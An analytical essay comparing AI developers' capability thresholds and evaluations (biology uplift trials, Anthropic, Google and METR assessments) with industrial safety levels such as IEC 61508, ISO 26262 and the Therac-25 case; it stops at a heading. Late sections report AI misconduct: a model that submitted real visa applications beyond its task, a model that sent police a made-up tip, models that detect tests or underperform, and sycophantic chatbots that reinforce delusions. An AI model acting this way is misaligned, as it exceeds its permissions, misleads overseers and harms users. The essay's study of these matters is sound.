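*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely at computers, reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On one coding task, novices with models averaged 0.778 and those with only the internet averaged 0.167. The group with models scored lower on only one benchmark, a set of long virology problems (0.534 versus 0.582), and that difference is small enough to be chance.

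The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants, mostly undergraduates, grew human cells, assembled DNA and tried to produce a harmless stand-in virus. They also had to learn to use a pipette and to measure RNA. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the list of supplies included materials they didn't need. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

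Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the success rate to about a 2.6-fold increase. Other measures favoured the models. In cell culture, people with models succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. They also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

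Anthropic's CB-1 threshold has no numerical cutoff, so it is hard to say whether a 1.4-fold gain would meet it. With that gain, if five novices in a hundred would succeed without a model, seven would succeed with one. The difference might matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying, but very little if three were. A larger trial would narrow the range around 1.4 but couldn't determine whether the gain meets the threshold.

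### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" on biology. The models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which it did not name, and found the results ambiguous. It said such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem, because it used models from mid-2025 and was published in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

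How well a result from old models applies to new ones depends on why the novices failed. A better model might not help them much if they lacked tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice, but it might help a lot if the old models gave them bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for the answer in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, a step that needed no laboratory skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them (21%) had gone on to produce the right DNA, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those instead. Only 29 people went into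 their final attempt with both the right pieces and the right method, which puts the success rate at 41%.

The true rate for novices in general may be lower, since people who solved the puzzle may also have been better at lab work. Even so, bad advice explains part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The older models also handled badly written prompts much worse, which matters because novices write a lot of them. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices can do in a laboratory, but it provides almost no evidence of a limit on what late-2026 models can do for them.

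Simulation is one way to get answers faster. According to Turner, an outside company tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 could carry out on its own, using three benign organisms. A developer can repeat a test like this for every new model, but it doesn't show whether a novice could do the physical laboratory work, which is the point in dispute.

### Safety margins and the final decision

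Tests take time, and models improve between them, so a developer needs a margin between the test result that serves as a warning and the dangerous capability itself. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that the warning would come while a dangerous model still needed six times the "effective compute" of the model being tested. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.

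Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Nobody knew how to tell in advance whether a sixfold increase in training would bring a slight gain in virology or a sudden leap. The company replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how much further work would improve a model's performance on the same tasks.

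At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for gaps in the method and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They also inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if the Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. However, the automatic requirement applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

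### The threshold for automated AI research

Evaluators can test biological capabilities with tasks that imitate laboratory work, but Anthropic's research threshold is harder to test because it depends partly on the pace of progress across the whole field of AI. One way to reach the threshold is for that pace to double.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is very different from doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which gives a ninefold effective scale-up. At double the pace, the scale-up in one year would be 81-fold.

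Suppose AI tools help researchers improve algorithms at twice the normal pace, ninefold a year instead of threefold. Computing power still grows threefold, since it depends on chips, buildings and electricity. The combined gain is 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold this way, which is two years of normal progress, researchers would have to improve algorithms at three times the normal pace.

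| One year of progress | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective scale-up | Equivalent in normal years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Algorithms at twice the pace | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithms at three times the pace | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Even the middle row is a high estimate of how much the tools help. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing time to run their experiments, and the easiest improvements may already have been made.

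Anthropic rewrote this definition twice in 2026. The February version described compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified progress. The July revision excluded cases in which a slowdown elsewhere cancels out AI's contribution. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

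Both times, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder for a model to reach. The company says that the April wording reflects what it had always meant and that the July wording fits the threshold's purpose. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic was revising the definition during the same months it was using it to assess its own models.

For the September release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model remained well below the ability of Anthropic's researchers and was speeding up their work in line with existing trends. METR (2026), an independent organisation that assesses AI models, made a preliminary check. It relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, all provided by Anthropic. METR also had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days and ran a few tests,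 one of which required the model to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own.

METR (2026) examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 and called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. METR was not paid for this work. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR has since published a broader assessment of how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. Outside evaluators need that kind of access because benchmark scores don't measure how fast a company's research is moving.

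### Precautionary classification

When tests leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer can treat the model as if it had, which is called precautionary classification. This follows from a change Anthropic made in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 under this rule. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

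The case for precaution is that filtering a harmless model costs Anthropic money and inconveniences some biologists, whereas leaving a dangerous model unfiltered could lead to many deaths. Suppose the filters cost $100 million a year and an attack would do $200 billion of damage. The filters are then worth having if they lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than one in 2,000. A developer could therefore be right to run them even if it thinks its model is probably below the threshold. Anthropic similarly cited the possible consequences to explain why its early tests and safeguards focused so heavily on biological weapons.

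One objection is that the decision becomes subjective. No test result marks the point at which a company can no longer rule something out, so two careful companies could look at the same scores and disagree. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its threshold for AI research in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore took the partial precaution of publishing a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

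A level assigned as a precaution is also weaker public evidence of danger. Anthropic had hoped that news of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But saying that a dangerous capability can't be ruled out is much less persuasive than saying that the model has it, and the company admits that its internal uncertainty has made a weak case for action across the industry. An outsider who learns that a model has ASL-3 safeguards can't tell from this whether the model is dangerous or its developer is merely unsure.

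For biological weapons, I think the argument from unequal costs outweighs these objections, because Anthropic found it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost. The argument gets weaker as safeguards become more expensive. RAND's strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. A company that had to meet that standard whenever it was in doubt would have even more reason to interpret its tests leniently.

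### Alert thresholds in Google's Gemini assessments

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). These give it another way to handle uncertainty, because it can report that a model is close to a CCL without treating the model as having reached it.

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and includes an exploratory look at misalignment. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed three months later. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas, both models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the newer one still did not provide the uplift required for the critical capability level (CCL). Google said it was continuing to apply safeguards in this area.

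Google's approach is similar in practice to Anthropic's. Both companies have put safeguards on models that they could not show had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic treats such a model as having reached the threshold, while Google records that it has not. A reader who compared only the official classifications could easily conclude that Google's model was safer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a broader assessment of a newer model, covering the CCLs for all three kinds of misuse and for loss of control. Google also applied its lower Tracked Capability Levels to weapons and loss of control, and used independent testers for each kind of misuse. In the weapons assessment, it separately examined whether the model could recognise tests or was underperforming on purpose. Google found that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people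 remain involved and the process as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

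## How conventional software safety assigns levels

Engineers were assigning safety levels to chemical plants, cars and aircraft long before anyone graded AI models. They base each level on how dependable a function has to be, and usually set it before anyone has built the function, so a high level is a requirement the designers have to meet. AI developers instead test a finished model to find out what it can do.

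In the standard method, engineers list the hazards a system poses in its intended setting. They rate each hazard, then work out how dependable each protective function must be to make the risk tolerable.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to specify how reliable a safety function must be. Suppose excess pressure would burst a chemical tank once every 10 years without protection, and the owner can tolerate one burst every 20,000 years. An automatic shut-off must make a burst 2,000 times less likely, so it can fail at most one in every 2,000 times the pressure gets too high. That requirement falls within SIL 3.

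| SIL | Functions that act on demand: chance of failing when needed | Functions that work continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

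Only dangerous failures count toward a safety function's SIL. A shut-off that closes when nothing is wrong costs the owner money but doesn't burst the tank. If even a SIL 4 function can't reduce the risk enough, engineers have to add another kind of protection, such as a mechanical relief valve.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a function in a particular plant. Software is sometimes called "SIL 2" on its own, which means little without saying which hazard the software guards against and what happens when it fails.

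Software also fits the table badly. Engineers can measure the rate at which valves wear out, but a program fails because of mistakes that are there from the start and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 addresses these mistakes with requirements for the development process. A function has to meet these requirements as well as the targets for hardware failure to qualify for its SIL.

Aviation sets numerical limits on failures of aircraft systems but not of their software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that American guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure with test flights. For software, engineers follow DO-178C, which regulators accept as one way to show that a program is fit to fly. DO-178C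 assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect a failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those need an independent check.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 |
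| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

According to *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, DO-178C assumes that other engineers have already worked out the software's safety requirements. The developers then trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it, and each line of code back up to a requirement. They must explain or remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement.

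### A worked example: unintended braking

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). The level depends on three ratings:

- Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time.
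- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

If any rating is zero, no ASIL applies. Otherwise, the level in the standard's look-up table follows the sum of the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, followed the ISO 26262 process for a typical car with antilock brakes and stability control. They identified nine hazards for the vehicle as a whole. One was unintended deceleration, which can happen if the control module raises the brake pressure on all four wheels when the driver isn't braking and no other system in the car has requested it.

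The danger depends on where the car is at the time. Becker and colleagues drew up 201 driving scenarios from six variables: speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. The table uses three simpler scenarios with illustrative ratings.

| The car brakes hard without a command | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a motorway at 120 km/h, with traffic behind | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
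| On a wet bend at 80 km/h | S3 | E3 | C2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| In a car park at 10 km/h | S1 | E3 | C1 | 5 | QM |

The worst case sets the level for the hazard, so the goal "the car must not brake without a command" gets ASIL C. Every part of the system that could violate the goal inherits that level. On the motorway, the driver behind has to avoid the crash. If more than one in ten such drivers would fail, controllability becomes C3 and the requirement rises to ASIL D.

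No one has measured that proportion very well. Van Eikema Hommes suggests that experiments could improve the industry's ratings of exposure and controllability. Assigning a car's safety level therefore involves a good deal of judgement, as an AI developer's classification does, although the method shows exactly where that judgement is used.

The level also depends on what else in the car is working. Becker and colleagues explain that an unintended swerve may get a lower ASIL if the brakes cause it than if the steering does, because the analysis for the brakes assumes that the driver can still steer.

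ISO 26262 lets engineers combine redundant parts to reach a higher level. For instance, a car has two headlights, so a manufacturer can build each to ASIL A and together they can satisfy ASIL B, provided that no single fault puts out both. The Volpe Center, a US government transport laboratory, said in a presentation that one strength of the standard is that a hazard's level doesn't depend on component failure rates. For braking, the process produced eight safety goals and 198 functional requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to build and test.

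### What went wrong with the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays took about a hundred times as much beam current, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the current was set for X-rays and the filter was missing, the patient received an enormous dose. Older machines had hardware interlocks to prevent this. AECL replaced many of these interlocks with software checks.

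In March 1986 a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for electron treatment. According to Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" and pressed the return key to move through the remaining fields. The screen showed the settings as verified. When she started the beam, the machine stopped with the message "MALFUNCTION 54", which her manual didn't explain. The display showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed.

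The patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations estimated the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to an area about a centimetre across. He died of complications five months later. Because of a timing error in the program, a quick correction could leave the machine with a mixture of X-ray and electron settings.

In software safety, "failure" normally means a case like this one, in which the operator asked for a particular treatment, the machine did something else, and it was clear afterwards that the machine was wrong.

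AECL's 1983 hazard analysis of the machine gave a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either. The analysis apparently left out programming errors, on the assumption that testing had reduced them. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company changed the turntable's position switches and claimed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude, though it had never reproduced the fault. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its machine modified that September, and Leveson and Turner report another overdose there in December.

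The software error that caused the Therac-25 accident in Tyler was also in an earlier model, the Therac-20, where it hurt nobody because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. An inspector who studied only the code would have given both machines the same grade. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which people use the software.

The accident was unusual in that it involved a coding error. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote in a retrospective that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its specification calls for but the specification is wrong. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she complains that most safety standards still concentrate on whether the code meets its requirements.

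### Four assumptions, and how a general-purpose model breaks them

The conventional method works best when a system has specified functions, causes harm by departing from them, operates in a setting with known limits, and has parts that behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. A brake controller meets all four conditions fairly well.

A frontier model has no comparable list of functions. Its developer trains it on a vast range of material and then must find out what it can do. Under DO-178C, developers should be able to trace a line of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a model's weights. Safety engineers normally write down a system's intended use and its foreseeable misuses. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios for AI, and that methods for anticipating them are immature, partly because a model's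 abilities vary with the prompt and the tools connected to it.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour, and malfunction as a departure from what the designers intended. By that definition, accurate laboratory advice to a would-be poisoner is not a hazard if the model is meant to answer questions accurately. The AI thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks mostly concern harm from models that work as intended.

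Six variables were enough to describe the driving conditions in the braking study. An AI model's conditions of use can change even when its weights don't, since it can work in a chat window one day and have access to a company's servers the next. Ziosi and colleagues point out that other firms also adapt models for new sectors, which blurs the line between user and producer, and that there is no standard method for listing who depends on what. An engineer could rate the hazards of each use separately, but the original developer doesn't know every future use.

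A brake sensor gives the same reading on a test bench as it would on the road under the same conditions, but some AI models can detect that they are being tested and may change their behaviour as a result.

### Conventional practice that already goes further

Conventional engineering also considers hazards that don't involve a malfunction, which makes the contrast less sharp. Van Eikema Hommes warned in 2016 that the definition of hazard in ISO 26262 might miss accidents in which several systems interact badly while each performs its intended function. The American military's standard, MIL-STD-882E, already had a broader definition, which includes any condition that could lead to death, injury or damage, whether or not something has malfunctioned.

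For cars, ISO 21448 now covers much of this gap. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Suppose a car's radar picks up a metal bridge and the emergency braking system stops the car on an empty motorway. The radar and the software may both be working as designed, but the hazard is the same unintended braking as in the earlier example. Engineers look for situations that trigger such behaviour and improve the design or restrict where the function operates. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on lane-keeping, but not deliberate abuse.

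Deliberate harm belongs to security engineering, which has levels of its own. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, grades protection by the attacker it has to withstand:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple methods, few resources and general skills.
- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attackers with moderate resources and specialist knowledge of control systems.
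- Level 4 protects against similar attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

AI developers use the same idea when they choose security for a model's weights, and they distinguish novices from experts in their weapons thresholds. But while a chemical plant's defences keep the attacker away from the plant, the person who misuses an AI model may be an ordinary customer, and the harm happens somewhere else, with materials the developer never sees. The model also makes the attacker more capable, so a fixed estimate of the attacker's skill soon becomes wrong.

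Combining safety and security levels is difficult even without general-purpose AI. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of machines controlled partly from remote data centres, lists mapping fallback controls and software updates onto both sets of levels as an unsolved problem.

Leveson's approach goes further than any of these standards by treating an accident as a loss of control over a whole system, including its operators and managers, which can happen without any component failing. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on this approach, analysts list the commands that each controller, human or automated, can give. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it at the wrong moment, or apply it for too long or with too much force. Becker and colleagues used STPA on the braking system alongside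 more traditional methods. They examined eleven commands from the control module and four from the driver, and found 159 ways a command could be unsafe. Some involved conflicting requests, where one vehicle system called for more braking and another for less.

Leveson also rejects the idea that a safety decision needs a failure probability. In every software accident that Leveson had investigated or read about in 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to convince decision-makers that the accident couldn't happen. The US Navy's submarine safety programme accepts only verifiable facts as evidence, not predicted probabilities. By 2017 the Navy had gone 54 years without losing a submarine covered by the programme, after previously losing one every three years on average. The programme involved more than this rule, so we can't tell from its record how much the rule contributed,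 but it does show that engineers can run a strict safety regime without predicted probabilities.

Several apparent differences between AI thresholds and conventional levels are matters of degree. Car makers already deal with harm that occurs without a malfunction. Roads are not fully bounded settings either, although a car encounters far less variety than an AI model does. AI systems lack a reliable failure probability, but DO-178C also assigns its levels without one.

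### Advice on AI in safety-critical systems

Standards bodies have begun to fit AI into this framework, mostly for systems with a specific task. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers the use of AI in safety-related systems, including risk factors, methods and constraints. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to work alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still governs the complete vehicle function and the conventional parts. Engineers derive the AI system's own safety requirements from those for the whole function.

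One common recommendation is to add a simpler safeguard around the AI. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a small monitor that engineers can verify even if they can't verify the vehicle's neural network. When the monitor detects a silent failure, in which the network gives a wrong answer with no sign of trouble, it puts the vehicle into a safe state, for example by slowing it down. The engineers can then argue that the vehicle meets its safety goals even when the network is wrong.

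The filters around a public chatbot follow the same plan, with refusal as the safe state. But a monitor is easy to verify only if its job is easy to define. An engineer can check a rule like "no brake pressure without a command." It is much harder to write a rule that separates a student's question about viruses from one asked by someone who intends harm, so the filter is often another trained model with errors of its own. Refusal also isn't always safe. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

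*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) also suggests measurements for AI agents that resemble those in functional safety: the rate of unsafe actions, whether an agent waits for confirmation, and whether people can interrupt it. The rate of unsafe actions looks most like a SIL, but it applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. An agent that takes one unsafe action in 10,000 office tasks may act unsafely far more often when someone tries to provoke it.

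Others want AI companies to adopt the hazard analysis used in conventional software safety before they adopt its numbers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observes that these companies publish thresholds and safeguards but don't describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI and found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. Mylius proposes using it as a check on capability thresholds, with language models doing part of the analysis. This seems a sensible use of STPA, because the method can find hazards that arise even when no component fails. However, analysts must specify who controls what, which is easier inside an AI company than across all of its customers.

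Ziosi and colleagues identify a gap between AI capability thresholds and the last step of the conventional method, in which a SIL specifies how much protection engineers must provide. Capability thresholds trigger safeguards but aren't tied to a tolerable level of harm, which makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google frameworks have no equivalent of the requirement that the tank's shut-off fail no more than once in 2,000 times. Better data on attackers and filters might eventually provide such a figure for some threats, so this too is a difference of degree.

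### The differences of kind

The conventional method needs a list of functions to start from, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Other machine learning systems can have a definite function, such as recognising pedestrians. Engineers can then say what counts as an error and how many errors they can accept, even if they don't understand how the system works. With a general-purpose model, they can do this for one use at a time but not for the model as a whole. AI developers instead start from the harms they fear, so they still have a list of hazards, but they lack the list of functions that normally shows engineers where to look for hazards.

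Conventional levels also do not account for a component capable enough to recognise a test and behave differently during it. The nearest precedent is the Volkswagen diesel software exposed in 2015, which detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. A trained model could acquire such behaviour without anyone writing it, and reading the code would not reveal it.

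## From preventing malfunction to preventing harm by capable systems

Safety engineers have always worked to protect people. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees follow when they write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. AI developers who try to prevent harm share this goal, but they also have to consider systems that work as intended. The Therac-25 injured patients when it did something other than what its operator had asked. Much of the harm that AI developers worry about would come from a model following its user's request, for example by competently helping someone make a poison.

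The claim is that as models become more capable, a growing share of the severe harm they are likely to cause comes from systems that work well but serve a user's harmful purpose or pursue a wrong aim. Because this claim is about shares, it could be true even if total harm fell or malfunctions still hurt many people.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes on any given task.
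2. When a user has a harmful purpose, those mistakes limit the damage.
3. Some users do have harmful purposes, and some models act on aims that nobody intended.
4. Competent help with a harmful plan can do far more damage than a typical mistake.

Some evidence for premise 1 comes from medicine. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, an early study of drug treatment for critically ill patients, found a high rate of life-threatening recommendations. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, made the fewest. Experts also found order-of-magnitude errors in Mythos 5.1's biology answers, which illustrate premise 2 because they make the model worse at advising on weapons. Some users clearly mean harm, but it is much less clear how often models act on unintended aims.

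Premise 4 is the weakest, because the damage from a mistake depends on what people let the model control. Recommending the wrong dose in a chat may harm one patient, while the same mistake in software that runs a hospital's pharmacy could harm hundreds.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose people ask a model a million drug questions a year, 2% of its answers are dangerously wrong, and one in 1,000 of those wrong answers kills a patient. Suppose also that ten groups a year try to build a weapon with the model's help, each has a one in 100,000 chance of success, and a success would kill 10,000 people. Now suppose a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5% but makes each group ten times as likely to succeed.

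| | Expected deaths a year from wrong answers | Expected deaths a year from weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, one million questions | 20 | 1 |
| Better model, one million questions | 5 | 10 |
| Better model, ten million questions | 50 | 10 |

With the better model, the total falls from 21 to 15, but weapons now account for most of it, which fits the argument. If doctors then consult the model ten times as often because it has improved, wrong answers become the larger danger again. The argument therefore holds only if error rates fall faster than people's reliance on models grows.

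The averages also don't show when the deaths occur. Wrong answers kill a few patients every year, so hospitals can count the deaths and learn from them. The weapon has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. A developer that waited for evidence from accidents would probably see none before those 10,000 deaths, which is a good reason to test for the capability in advance.

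### Four cases

One way to apply the division is to ask whether a more capable model would have done less harm or more. The problem was malfunction if it would have done less, and competence if it would have done more.

| Case | Did the user get what they asked for? | Would a more capable model do less harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a drug dose | No | Yes |
| A model gives an attacker correct weapons advice | Yes | No |
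| An agent exceeds its authority to finish a task | Partly | Depends on which ability improves |
| A chatbot deepens a vulnerable user's delusion | Often | Unclear |

An invented drug dose is a clear example of malfunction. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked free chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury who were on continuous dialysis. These doses are hard to get right because damaged kidneys clear a drug slowly while the dialysis machine also removes some of it. The chatbots' recommendations varied widely, often disagreed with the published literature, and came with made-up citations and a confident tone. A 2026 study of HIV drugs, *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, describes a similar error, in which a chatbot advised leaving two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid when guidelines require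 four. In these cases the patient, the doctor and the developer all want the right answer, so making the model more accurate makes it safer.

Correct weapons advice also causes harm through the model's competence. The attacker gets what they wanted, and more accurate advice would make the harm worse. The model's competence is why the system needs a filter. But if the developer trained the model to refuse such requests and put a filter in front of it, those safeguards malfunctioned when the advice got through, even though the model's knowledge of biology was sound.

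The agent case doesn't fit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

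A weaker model would probably have stopped at the missing page. Finding and submitting the live form took some skill, so in that sense the model was too competent. But a model with the same skill and better judgement would also have stopped. This kind of harm requires both skill and poor judgement, so a developer that improves only the model's skill will make it worse.

In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model had made up a fact, as the dosing chatbots did, and then acted on it without permission.

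The delusion case fits worst. A user who believes they have a secret mission may want the chatbot to agree, and it often does. Researchers call a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering its users sycophancy. The chatbot may have the relevant knowledge and agree anyway. *When the market asks no price* cites a finding by Shiromani and colleagues that models can represent the correct answer internally and still override it to agree with the user. It also cites a finding that models trained for reasoning construct justifications for users' mistaken suggestions while scoring higher on benchmarks, so greater ability may not eliminate sycophancy.

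On the other hand, a more perceptive model might detect more of the delusions that users express subtly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes experiments in which Yeung and colleagues simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees and were more likely to do so when the user expressed them subtly.

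How much the chatbot contributes to the harm is hard to determine. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* treats the harm as an interaction between the person, the platform and their circumstances, and notes that people who are already unwell may use chatbots more. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. That estimate comes from automated analysis and doesn't measure how many of these people would have been ill anyway.

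A sceptical commentary, *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, notes that patients in earlier decades believed radio and television were sending them messages. It still holds chatbots partly responsible, because developers train them to satisfy users, whereas a therapist would gently challenge a delusion. If that is right, the chatbot did what its training rewarded, and the developers chose the wrong behaviour to reward. Leveson found the same pattern in conventional software, where most accidents come from programs that meet a flawed specification.

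### How the argument for safety changes

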